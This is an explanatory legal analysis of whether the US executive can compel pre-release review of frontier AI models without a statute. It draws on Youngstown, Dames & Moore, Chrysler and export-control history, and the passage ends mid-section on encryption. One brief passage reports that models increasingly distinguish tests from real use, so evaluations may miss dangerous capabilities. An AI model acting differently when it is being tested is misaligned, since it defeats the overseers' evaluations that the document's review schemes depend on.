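# Legal basis for executive-branch pre-release review of AI models without a statute

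## What is pre-release review, and what does "without statute" mean?

Pre-release review is a government's examination of an AI model before the developer releases it to customers or the public. It may be voluntary or compulsory. In the United States it is formally voluntary, because Congress has passed no law requiring developers to show the government a model before release. Lawyers interviewed for Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) say the country has no comprehensive federal AI law, only a patchwork of state laws and presidential orders. Federal officials have acted anyway, using powers that Congress mostly created for other purposes. How far those powers extend depends on what the government demands and which type of legal instrument it uses.

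### The models, and why a government might want to test them

The models at issue are frontier models, general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. The same model may write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry.

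Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines them as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behavior by adjusting how much each part of its input counts. Anyone with the weights, the model's architecture and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for download, which makes the model "open-weight". Others offer a hosted model, which people use over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's servers. This difference matters for review because a developer can publish weights later but cannot take them back once they are out, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. A provider can switch off a hosted model the day a problem turns up, but an open-weight model can be held back only before its release.

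Governments were already interested in testing models by 2023, but the matter became more urgent in Washington in April 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported for the company in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it first to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so that they could repair their software. These were Anthropic's claims about its own product, but the British government's AI Security Institute checked some of them. In the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimates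 that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test does not show how the model would perform against a well-guarded target. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities* records another point from sceptics, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch led to no catastrophe. Even so, an NPR story, Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, singles out the Mythos announcement among the events that moved the White House away from its hands-off policy.

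The case for early government review rests mostly on timing. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argue that developers increasingly know what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse can prepare. A few weeks' warning would let agencies help those institutions find and patch their weak points. Review would not guarantee much about the model itself. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing may miss a dangerous capability.

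### Report, access and hold

"Review" can mean three quite different demands on a developer.

A reporting requirement makes a developer give the government information about a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to disclose, among other things, the results of their own safety tests. Developers would give the government documents without handing over the model itself.

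A demand for access is a demand for the model itself, so that government staff can test it. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners". (News accounts, NPR's among them, often describe this as 30 days before release to the public. The order counts back from the earlier date, when selected outside companies get the model.)

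A hold is a delay or refusal of public release. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, described one in a May 2026 television interview quoted by Encode AI, saying that future models might be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The closest example so far is the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, which led Anthropic to take two models offline. Customers already had those models, so the letter worked as a recall, but an agency with the power to stop distribution days after release might also claim the power to block a release.

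Legal authority to make one of these demands does not include authority to make the others. Ball and Frazier's reading of the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the President direct and survey industry for national defense, is an example. Title VII of the act lets the government gather information from companies by taking testimony or inspecting their books, records and properties. The government usually uses this power to find weak points in supply chains, and Ball and Frazier conclude that forcing a company to disclose a model does not fit neatly into any part of the act. On their view, the DPA might support a demand for a report but would not support a demand for access to the model.

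The government can also have access without a hold, as under Executive Order 14409. The law firm WilmerHale stresses in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that participating developers keep control over when they release. If government testers found something alarming in the fourth week, the developer could still lawfully launch in the fifth. A hold can also exist without access. For example, the government could instruct a developer to stop serving certain customers without receiving a copy of the model. Officials who can block a model but cannot examine it have to rely on what the developer or someone else tells them about it.

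The demands also burden the developer in different ways. A report takes staff time and reveals some secrets. Access may expose the weights, the company's most valuable asset, and a hold makes it lose sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor. Congress therefore has reason to grant one power and withhold another. In practice, an agency that can hold a release can also use that power to obtain reports and access, since a developer whose launch is blocked has a strong incentive to comply. But a court reviewing the demand will look at what the statute grants, regardless of the agency's leverage.

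### Which legal instruments bind a developer

American law ranks different kinds of law, and a lower kind has force only as far as the higher ones allow. The Constitution is at the top. It binds the government, including Congress and the President, but places almost no duties directly on private companies. Statutes, the laws that Congress passes, come next. Within constitutional limits, a statute can bind anyone, including AI developers, and can punish violations with fines or prison.

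A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under power a statute gives it, usually after publishing a draft and taking public comments. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, such rules have the force of law and bind members of the public.

Executive orders cause most of the confusion. A President can use one to direct the agencies, because their officials work under him, but reaching a private company is harder. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report, that an order has legal effect only if it draws on the President's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated to him, and that few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone. In *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills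 because he had neither kind of power. Orders are also easy to undo. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, without a vote in Congress.

Agencies issue some documents without public rulemaking, and these rank below executive orders. Most are guidance, in which an agency explains how it reads a law or plans to use its discretion. Guidance does not bind the public; in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015), the Supreme Court repeated that interpretive rules "do not have the force and effect of law". But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, can inform a firm by letter that it now needs a license for a specified export. This "is-informed letter" binds the firm because a regulation provides for it and a statute authorizes the regulation.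 A document's legal force therefore depends more on the authority behind it than on its rank, so a letter backed by a statute can stop a company when a presidential order without legal authority cannot.

A voluntary agreement ranks lowest and binds only those who sign it, on the terms they accept. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, tests models under such agreements. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the review process in the June order back to CAISI's agreements with developers. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered access before and after public release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that these agreements did not include every frontier company.

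### Three meanings of "without statute"

People who say that the executive branch is acting "without statute" may have any of three situations in mind.

In the plainest sense of "without statute", no act of Congress supports the measure. The review provisions of Executive Order 14409 come close to this. The order's opening line cites "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" without naming a particular law, and section 3(c) bars reading the review provisions as authority for mandatory licensing. Such a measure can organise federal agencies and invite companies to take part, but companies can decline.

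Sometimes a statute expired and the President kept its rules in effect under emergency powers. Export control is the leading example. For most of the years between 1994 and 2018, no export-control statute was in force, but exporters still needed licenses because the regulations rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the President regulate certain foreign transactions after he declares an emergency.

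In the remaining case, officials apply a statute that is in force to something its drafters never considered. The 2023 order based its reporting duty on the DPA, a 1950 law about industrial production. The June 2026 letter applied export-control law to models that customers use over the internet. "Without statute" here means without a statute written for pre-release review, and lawyers can disagree in good faith about whether the existing law covers the new use.

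Nearly every measure that has put real pressure on a company relies on a statute that has lapsed or whose meaning has been stretched. The common claim that the government has no authority over frontier models therefore settles less than it seems to. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) makes a more careful version of this claim. It argues that agencies may regulate particular uses of AI, such as medical devices or aircraft, but that none may restrict the publication of open weights or access to a hosted model unless Congress explicitly grants that power. Nine months later, the government restricted access to two hosted models. It used export-control law, which Ball and Frazier had left off their shortlist of likely statutes less than six weeks earlier, in early May 2026. Their list included the DPA, IEEPA and the Communications Act of 1934. This doesn't prove the paper wrong, since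 a company may obey an unlawful order because fighting it would do it more harm. But it suggests that missing or doubtful authority will not by itself stop an agency from acting, and that the question of authority has to be argued statute by statute.

### Four questions for any claimed authority

Four questions test whether an existing power can support a given demand:

1. Does a statute reach this product?
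2. Does it allow this demand?
3. Did the government follow the required procedure?
4. Does a penalty attach to refusal?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the developer has a legal ground to refuse. If only the last answer is no, the developer has a legal duty but little reason to fear breaking it.

Whether a statute covers a product usually depends on how the statute defines its terms. The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. In April 2020, President Trump used it to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic, so the Act can apply well beyond tanks and steel. It is much less clear which of these categories, if any, includes model weights on a private server. Even a statute that covers AI models may treat requiring a developer to report on a model, give the government access to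 it, and hold its release differently, as Title VII of the DPA does.

A measure can fail on procedure even where Congress plainly gave the power. Richards gives the example that the DPA bars the President from using its allocation powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he first finds that the material is scarce and critical to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met. Other statutes take effect only once the President's directive appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. An agency that wants to bind a whole industry by regulation must normally publish a draft and invite comment, which takes months, while developers release new models every few weeks.

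Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty for a developer that does not take part. WilmerHale describes the order's framework as relying on incentives rather than statutory enforcement, but expects that the framework's provisions may be added to government contracts over time. A developer that sells to federal agencies could then lose business by declining a review that no law requires.

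## Can an executive order alone bind an AI developer?

Executive Order 14409 invites developers to let the government test their models. A later order could command them to do so. Officials would have to carry out that order, but a developer would have to obey it only if a court could find legal authority for it outside the order.

Some executive orders bind only the government's own staff. Executive Order 14434 of September 2026 tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order puts no obligations on private parties, carries no penalty and does not change the statutory definition of AI, which only Congress can do. In October the President posted that the White House considers anyone who keeps using the old term "THE ENEMY", but a company that does so breaks no law.

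### The steel seizure

The leading case on how far a president can control a private company by executive order is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952; opinions on FindLaw). In late 1951, during the Korean War, the steel companies and their workers' union could not agree on a new contract. After federal mediators and then a wage board failed to settle the dispute, the union called a national strike for 9 April 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

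Truman's order cited the Constitution, the laws of the United States and his position as commander in chief, but no particular statute. The opening line of Executive Order 14409 uses similar wording. Two statutes let the President take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions. Its lawyers called the seizure procedure in one of these statutes, the DPA, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. They argued instead that the President had inherent power to avert a national catastrophe.

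The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3. Justice Black wrote for the majority that the President's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". He found no statute that authorized the seizure, and noted that Congress had rejected an amendment allowing such seizures when it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act on labor disputes in 1947. He did not find the power in the Constitution either. He reasoned that the President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed is a duty to carry out laws that others make. Truman's order resembled a statute, in Black's view, because it gave reasons for a policy, set rules of conduct and authorized an official to write more rules. He also wrote that the President's command of the armed forces did not extend to taking private property at home to keep a labor dispute from stopping production.

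An order that every developer "shall" hand over its models for testing would have the same features. The government could answer that 30 days of testing leaves the developer in charge of its business, whereas Sawyer took over the mills. Testing is a lighter burden, but Black objected to the President making the rule at all, so his objection applies regardless of the burden.

### Justice Jackson's three categories

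Justice Jackson joined Black's opinion but also wrote his own, and later courts have relied heavily on it. He thought that the President's powers rise and fall with what Congress has done on the same subject, and he sorted the possibilities into three groups:

1. Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The President then has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, and anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden.
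2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Here the President can rely only on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the two branches may share authority. The outcome is likely to depend more on events than on abstract theory.
3. The act conflicts with the express or implied will of Congress. The President's power is "at its lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control.

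Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last group. Congress had passed statutes on seizing plants that refused government orders, condemning property for public use, and handling strikes that threatened the wider economy, and Truman had used none of them.

In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), Justice Rehnquist wrote for the Supreme Court that Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power were useful, but that executive actions fall along a spectrum from explicit congressional authorization to explicit congressional prohibition. A compulsory AI review order could fall at several points on that spectrum, depending on what the government could show about Congress's position on such review.

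### If Congress has authorized the order

Government lawyers would want to argue that the order rests on an existing statute, because orders backed by Congress can bind nearly everyone. In 1971 President Nixon froze prices and wages across the country by executive order. In *Amalgamated Meat Cutters & Butcher Workmen v. Connally*, a three-judge federal court rejected a union's claim that the order was invalid on its face. Unlike Truman, Nixon was acting under a statute, which Congress had passed in 1970 to let the President stabilize prices and wages.

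It is hard to find a statute that covers both AI models and the particular demand. *Dames & Moore* shows how closely a court may read even a broad emergency law. After Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage in November 1979, President Carter froze Iranian assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). In January 1981 the two countries agreed to free the hostages and send Americans' claims against Iran to an international tribunal. To carry out the agreement, Carter and then President Reagan issued executive orders that canceled the court orders American creditors had used to tie up Iranian property and suspended the creditors' lawsuits. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm which claimed that Iran owed it about $3.4 million for work on a planned nuclear power plant, sued to stop both measures.

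IEEPA lets the President "nullify" and "compel" dealings in property in which a foreign country has an interest. The Supreme Court held that those words covered the canceled court orders, but that the statute did not authorize the suspension of the lawsuits. If the government relied on IEEPA or the DPA for pre-release review, the Court would likewise compare each demand (for a report, for access or for a hold on release) with the words of the statute. Courts are also reluctant to find powers of great economic and political significance in vague statutory language, a principle known as the major questions doctrine.

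### If Congress has been silent

If the government can find no such statute, its best remaining argument is that Congress has neither required nor forbidden pre-release review, and that the President may act under his own powers over foreign affairs and the military. A model that can break into defense networks is a military concern wherever its developer is based. Jackson himself said he would allow the "widest latitude" to the President's command of the nation's forces when the President turns them against the outside world. And the Supreme Court said in *Dames & Moore* that courts should not treat Congress's failure to delegate a power in foreign policy or national security as disapproval.

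But Jackson refused the same latitude when the President uses the command power at home to intervene in a lawful economic dispute, and he denied that the President may seize property without legal support merely because it is "important or even essential for the military". Defenders of broad foreign-affairs powers often cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), but Jackson classed it among the cases in which Congress had authorized the President to act. The President can order the Pentagon to harden its own networks against a new model, but it doesn't follow that he can make a private company hand the model over.

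The government could also argue acquiescence, meaning that Congress has accepted a practice by letting it continue. In *Dames & Moore*, the Supreme Court upheld the suspension of lawsuits even though no statute authorized it, because presidents had long settled citizens' claims against foreign governments, including at least ten times since 1952. Congress had also supported the practice by creating a commission in 1949 to distribute the money from such settlements and repeatedly amending the law as presidents reached new ones.

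AI testing has no comparable history. CAISI's testing is recent and depends on developers' consent, so Congress has at most acquiesced in voluntary testing. The closest thing to a compulsory practice is the reporting duty in the 2023 order, which lasted less than fifteen months. Congress's silence is also weak evidence of consent on its own. Members may fail to act because they disagree with one another, expect a court to settle the matter, or lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Truman twice told Congress that he had seized the steel mills, and Congress did nothing either time, but the Supreme Court still ruled against his order.

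The President would have the most promising case for a short hold on one model in an emergency. Justice Burton, who also voted against Truman, said that the steel dispute was not comparable to an imminent invasion or a threatened attack, and he left open what the President might do in such a case. If intelligence showed that a hostile state planned to use a model against the power grid as soon as it was released, a court might well hesitate to block the hold. A standing rule requiring every developer to submit every advanced model for 30 days would be much harder to defend on that ground, because it would apply even when no one was threatening an attack.

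### If Congress has pointed the other way

An opponent of the order would say that Congress has already passed laws on how the government obtains information from industry and controls dangerous goods, each with its own limits and procedures. A President who bypasses those laws to demand access to models resembles Truman, who passed over three statutory routes and created his own. The opponent could add that members of Congress have proposed bills on frontier models, but that none has become a law requiring review.

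The argument that Congress has implicitly rejected pre-release review is weaker than the argument in *Youngstown*, where Congress had considered the power Truman claimed and voted it down. A bill that never reaches a vote is much weaker evidence of what Congress wants, and the existing statutes on industrial information and exports were not written to settle who may test an AI model. The licensing clause in Executive Order 14409, section 3(c), doesn't help an opponent of review either, because Jackson's test depends on the will of Congress, not the President's.

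Without a supporting statute, a compulsory review order would probably fall somewhere between acting where Congress has been silent and acting against its will. The order would be harder for the President to defend if it conflicted with the will of Congress, but a standing, industry-wide duty would likely be invalid either way.

### Why a regulation does not solve the problem

A President might try to strengthen the order by telling the Commerce Department to turn it into a regulation. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court explained the requirements a regulation must meet to be binding.

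Chrysler sold vehicles to the government, and an executive order on equal employment required contractors to report on their workforces. Labor Department regulations allowed the government to release these reports. When outsiders requested Chrysler's reports, the company sued, relying partly on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information unless the disclosure is "authorized by law". The government argued that its own regulations provided that authorization.

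The justices unanimously disagreed. A regulation has the force of law only if it affects individual rights and obligations, comes from a grant of legislative power by Congress, and follows the procedures Congress has imposed. The Labor Department's rules affected rights but failed the other two requirements. The statutes that arguably supported the executive order were not concerned with publishing trade secrets, and the department had skipped public notice and comment. The government also cited a statute that lets department heads manage their records and internal affairs. The Court called this a "housekeeping statute" and held that it granted no power to make rules of this kind.

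A Commerce Department rule requiring access to frontier models would therefore need to rest on a statute that covers that requirement. A rule that cited only the executive order would have the same legal weakness as the order, even after months of public comment.

### Why disobedience may not be a crime

Even a valid rule does not automatically carry a punishment. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), the Supreme Court heard the case of two men accused of grazing sheep without a permit on the Sierra Forest Reserve in California. The Secretary of Agriculture had required grazing permits by regulation, but no act of Congress mentioned them. The men argued that Congress could not let an official create crimes.

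They lost because the statute itself provided that anyone who broke the Secretary's rules "shall be punished" with a fine of up to $500, up to twelve months in prison, or both. Congress had made the breach a crime, and the Court wrote that "the statute, not the Secretary, fixes the penalty." Congress left the Secretary to fill in details that differed from forest to forest.

It contrasted an earlier case, *United States v. Eaton*, about a dealer in oleomargarine (a butter substitute) who had not kept the account books that a tax regulation required. Congress had authorized a tax official to make regulations but had set no penalty for breaking that one, so the dealer had committed no offense. A President who wrote "violators shall pay a fine of $10 million" into an executive order would have a weaker legal basis than the official in *Eaton*, who had a statute that let him make rules.

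### Closing clauses and revocation

Like most modern executive orders, Executive Order 14409 ends with a few standard paragraphs. They appear in section 5 of the Federal Register text and affect how much the rest of the order can do.

One clause requires officials to implement the order "consistent with applicable law". They can therefore carry it out only as far as existing statutes permit, and the clause cannot give them a power they lack. If Truman's order had included the phrase, Sawyer would have needed a statute that allowed him to seize the steel mills, and no such statute existed.

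Under another clause, the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the United States. Developers that take part voluntarily therefore cannot enforce Section 3's call for "appropriate confidentiality" when the government receives a model. If an agency leaked the model's secrets, the developer would need a contract or a statute to sue. In *Chrysler*, the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself, although they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to disclose their information.

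Section 3(c) says that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licensing requirement, and a further clause preserves whatever authority the law already gives each agency. If an agency had power under some statute to demand a license on 1 June 2026, it still had that power after the President signed the order on 2 June. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, goes further than the text when it says the order bars the government from turning review into a mandatory licensing requirement.

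Section 3(c) also does not bind the President who signed it. He or a successor can amend or revoke it by signing another order. Regulations that agencies properly issued under a statute while the order was in force may survive, since repealing them normally requires a new rulemaking. But a testing program that rests on the order alone can end as soon as the order is revoked. A developer therefore cannot count on a compulsory order lasting or a voluntary one staying voluntary.

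### What happens if a developer refuses?

Suppose an executive order says that every developer of a frontier model "shall" give CAISI access for 30 days before public release. The order cites the Constitution and the laws of the United States but names no statute. A developer in San Francisco refuses and says it will release its model on Monday.

CAISI could write back and insist, but its letter would have no more legal force than the order. CAISI could not fine the developer, because an agency needs a statute to impose fines. The Commerce Department could then refer the matter to the Justice Department, which represents the government in court.

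A criminal case would start in a federal district court, here probably the Northern District of California. Prosecutors would have to name the statute that the developer had broken. The trial court's opinion in *United States v. Grimaud*, which the Supreme Court reversed on other grounds, repeats a rule that goes back to *United States v. Hudson* in 1812: nothing is a federal crime unless a statute defines the act and sets a penalty. No statute makes it an offense to disobey an executive order as such, so the judge should dismiss the charge, and the penalty would be zero. (The developer would be in a different position if it lied to officials about its plans, since a separate statute punishes false statements to the government.)

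The Justice Department could instead bring a civil suit in the same court and ask for an injunction, a court order to hand over the model or delay the launch. The government would have to show what legal duty the developer was breaching, so it would again have to argue about *Youngstown*. It might try to avoid that by claiming a general right to ask courts for protection against grave dangers. An Attorney General made a claim of this kind in 1949, as Jackson recorded in a footnote to his *Youngstown* opinion. But the government would then have to prove that the model was dangerous without having tested it. If a judge granted the injunction, the developer would finally face a penalty for refusing, since it would be in contempt of court and could have to pay fines until it complied.

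The President might skip the courts and order officials to take the model weights, as Truman took the steel mills. The developer would then be the one to sue, and *Youngstown* would be its main authority. Taking the weights would be harder than taking nominal control of a steel mill, because officials would need to get into secured servers and would probably need the company's engineers to run the model.

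Officials would probably find it easier to pressure developers through a different statute that does carry penalties, or by withholding government business. In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn*, a federal appeals court held that Congress had authorized the President to deny contracts above $5 million to companies that ignored "voluntary" wage and price standards.

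A developer that doubts the order is lawful might still prefer to comply under protest and sue, as the steel companies did. The courts moved very fast in that case, with a district judge ruling within about three weeks of the seizure and the Supreme Court within eight. Even at that speed, a 30-day review would have ended before the final judgment, and the government would already have tested the model.

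## How did export control work while its statute had lapsed?

Between 1979 and 2018, presidents ran the country's export controls on civilian technology mostly by executive order. The statute behind those controls, the Export Administration Act of 1979, was out of force for about 27 of those 39 years, but courts still convicted people who exported without a license. Each time the act lapsed, the president declared an emergency and relied on a second statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Congress had written with such lapses in mind. Truman could not take the steel mills by order because he had no such statute to rely on.

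### A law that kept expiring

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and since 1949 Congress has delegated part of that power to the President through export-control laws. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the President restrict exports for reasons of national security, foreign policy or short supply at home. The Commerce Department implemented the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which specify which goods, software and technology need a license and for which destinations.

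Congress gave export control laws expiry dates on purpose. The Carter administration asked for a permanent statute in 1977, but Congress refused because it wanted to review such important legislation periodically (Harris and Bialos, 1985, *The Strange New World of United States Export Controls*).

It then struggled to finish the reviews on time. In 1984 the House and Senate could not agree on the Defense Department's role in licensing or on sanctions against South Africa. In September 2001 the Senate passed a new export act by 85 votes to 14, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*, the House version went no further than its committees. The gaps became longer:

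| Period without an export statute | Executive order | Emergency law used |
|---|---|---|
| Three gaps of 14 to 29 days, 1972–1974 | 11677, 11796, 11810 | Trading with the Enemy Act |
| October 1976 to June 1977 | 11940 | Trading with the Enemy Act |
| October to December 1983 | 12444 | IEEPA |
| March 1984 to July 1985 | 12470 | IEEPA |
| September 1990 to March 1993 | 12730 | IEEPA |
| A few days in mid-1994 | 12923 | IEEPA |
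| August 1994 to November 2000 | 12924 | IEEPA |
| August 2001 to August 2018 | 13222 | IEEPA |

The last gap ended when Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which has no expiry date. The national emergency remained in force, and the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2025) renewed it for another year because a few sanctions provisions of the old act still depended on it.

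### How an emergency replaced the statute

The lapse of 2001 shows the mechanism:

1. The act was due to expire on 20 August 2001. Without another grant of power from Congress behind them, the EAR would then have stopped binding anyone.
2. On 17 August, President Bush signed Executive Order 13222, *Continuation of Export Control Regulations* (2001). He found that foreigners' "unrestricted access" to American goods and technology, now that the act was expiring, was an unusual and extraordinary threat to the country. IEEPA requires such a finding, and the threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad.
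3. On that basis he declared a national emergency, which brought IEEPA's powers into play. They include the power to "prevent or prohibit" the export of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.
4. He used those powers to keep the EAR in effect. Exporters dealt with the same office and consulted the same list as before.
5. Each August, he and his successors published a notice renewing the emergency, which would otherwise have ended on its anniversary.
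6. Anyone who broke the rules faced the penalties in IEEPA, since those in the 1979 act had lapsed with it.

The second step is the weak point, because the event that set off the emergency was Congress's failure to pass a bill. President Reagan's budget director, Stockman, told him so in the memo *Proposed Executive Order Entitled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations"* (1983). Harris and Bialos seriously doubted that this met the legal test. A House report on IEEPA had described emergencies as "by their nature rare and brief", whereas the leakage of technology abroad was the everyday problem that export law existed to handle. They added that the expiry of an American statute may not be a threat whose source is outside the United States. The regulations rested on the last of these emergencies for 17 years.

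They still concluded that the regulations were valid. The same House report had stated that the President could invoke IEEPA during a lapse to keep the EAR in effect. Congress also kept funding the system. For 1985, a year in which the controls rested on an emergency order, it approved the roughly $22.7 million that the Commerce Department had requested to run them. Under Justice Jackson's categories, these presidents were acting with Congress's authorization, or close to it.

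### What the courts decided

The most detailed court ruling on this question is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Spawr Optical Research, Inc.* (1982). Walter and Frances Spawr ran a small California company that polished mirrors for lasers. In 1976 the Commerce Department refused them a license to sell some mirrors to the Soviet Union because it said the mirrors had "significant strategic applications". In February 1977 they shipped mirrors to Switzerland anyway, and an associate relabeled the boxes and sent them on to Moscow. A jury convicted them. The trial court fined the company $100,000 and placed both Spawrs on probation for five years, with Walter to spend the first six months in a jail-type institution.

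The 1969 export statute had expired on 1 October 1976, and Congress did not revive it until June 1977. President Ford had kept the regulations in effect under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. He relied on emergencies that Truman had declared in 1950 over the Korean War and Nixon in 1971 over a monetary crisis, without declaring a new one. The Spawrs argued that there was no genuine emergency, that the regulations had no rational connection to one, and that Congress had meant to end the controls when it let the statute lapse.

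The court rejected all three arguments. It declined to examine whether an emergency existed, calling that an essentially political question. It did review whether the President's action fitted the powers Congress had given him, and it found a rational link between keeping strategic goods from the Soviet Union and Truman's proclamation, which referred to preventing aggression. On Congress's intentions, the judges noted that presidents had bridged three earlier lapses with almost identical orders and that Congress had expressed approval of the practice. They also quoted Representative Jonathan Bingham, who told a 1977 hearing that the emergency law was one reason Congress had let the export law expire so often.

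*Spawr* is weaker authority for IEEPA than for the 1917 act, which let the President define "national emergency" himself. IEEPA instead requires an unusual and extraordinary threat, and the Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether courts could review more under IEEPA.

In *United States v. Mechanic* (1987), the Fifth Circuit became the first appeals court to face the question under IEEPA, but it did not have to answer it because the defendants did not claim that the emergency was a sham. In April 1985, when the controls rested solely on Reagan's emergency order, customs agents watched Bahram and Mary Mechanic repack a device used in developing radar and missile-tracking systems. They put it in a footlocker, which a third man checked onto a flight to Zurich. The Mechanics argued that only a regulation, and no statute, made it a crime to *attempt* an illegal export. They also argued that IEEPA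 was void because it let Congress cancel an emergency without the President's signature, a kind of veto the Supreme Court had recently struck down.

The Fifth Circuit upheld the convictions. It followed *Grimaud*, the sheep-grazing case, in holding that people can be punished for breaking an agency's rules, and it thought that the power to prohibit exports must include the power to stop people on their way to the airport. It briefly rejected the challenge to IEEPA because the statute provides that if one part is invalid, the rest remains in force.

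Neither court decided whether the lapse of a statute qualifies as an emergency under IEEPA. Harris and Bialos predicted that judges would avoid the issue, and other exporters' challenges to the practice during the long lapse after 1994 failed. A President who declares an emergency over AI could expect similar restraint on whether the emergency exists, but not on whether IEEPA permits the specific action he then takes.

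### What was weaker under emergency powers

The clearest loss was in penalties. According to Harris and Bialos's comparison of the two laws as they stood in the mid-1980s, the 1979 act allowed a court to fine a company up to $1 million or five times the value of the exports, whichever was greater, for a willful violation. IEEPA's maximum fine was $50,000. A company that illegally sold $10 million of equipment therefore risked a fine of up to $50 million while the act was in force, but no more than $50,000 during a lapse. The Commerce Department could not keep the higher maximum by regulation. The White House conceded this in a draft of Reagan's 1983 message to Congress, which continued the old rules except where they conflicted with certain sections of IEEPA, including the one on penalties.

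The Congressional Research Service lists other weaknesses. Commerce's enforcement agents lost their police powers when the act lapsed and had to become special deputy marshals to work as law-enforcement officers. IEEPA did not explicitly protect the confidentiality of license applications, which matters to a company that has described an unreleased product to the government. The 1979 act had largely barred lawsuits, but IEEPA gave the President no power to do so. This gave exporters somewhat better access to the courts during a lapse, though Harris and Bialos thought exporters would rarely win.

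They also found it arguable that IEEPA did not authorize "denial orders", by which the Commerce Department bars a company from all exports. IEEPA mentions fines, prison and demands for records, but not denial orders. They expected courts to allow the orders anyway, because they amount to a prohibition on exports.

Most of these gaps had less practical effect than the legal texts suggested. In the 2008 fiscal year, seven years after the act lapsed, the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, reviewed 21,213 license applications, approved 84 percent of them and denied 1 percent. Congress also raised IEEPA's criminal penalties in 2007 to $1 million and 20 years in prison, and its civil penalty to $250,000. After that, an individual could receive a longer sentence under the emergency regime than under the act it replaced.

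A lapse increased the President's power in one respect, because the 1979 act had limited him as well as exporters, and IEEPA did not carry those limits over. Harris and Bialos warned in 1985 that a President could ignore the old restrictions and redesign the whole system for as long as the emergency lasted. President Clinton did something similar for encryption in 1996.

### Encryption and review before export

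Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its strength depends partly on the length of the key, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities for an attacker to try as a 40-bit key. The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that intercepts and decodes foreign communications, therefore had an interest in what encryption American companies sold abroad.

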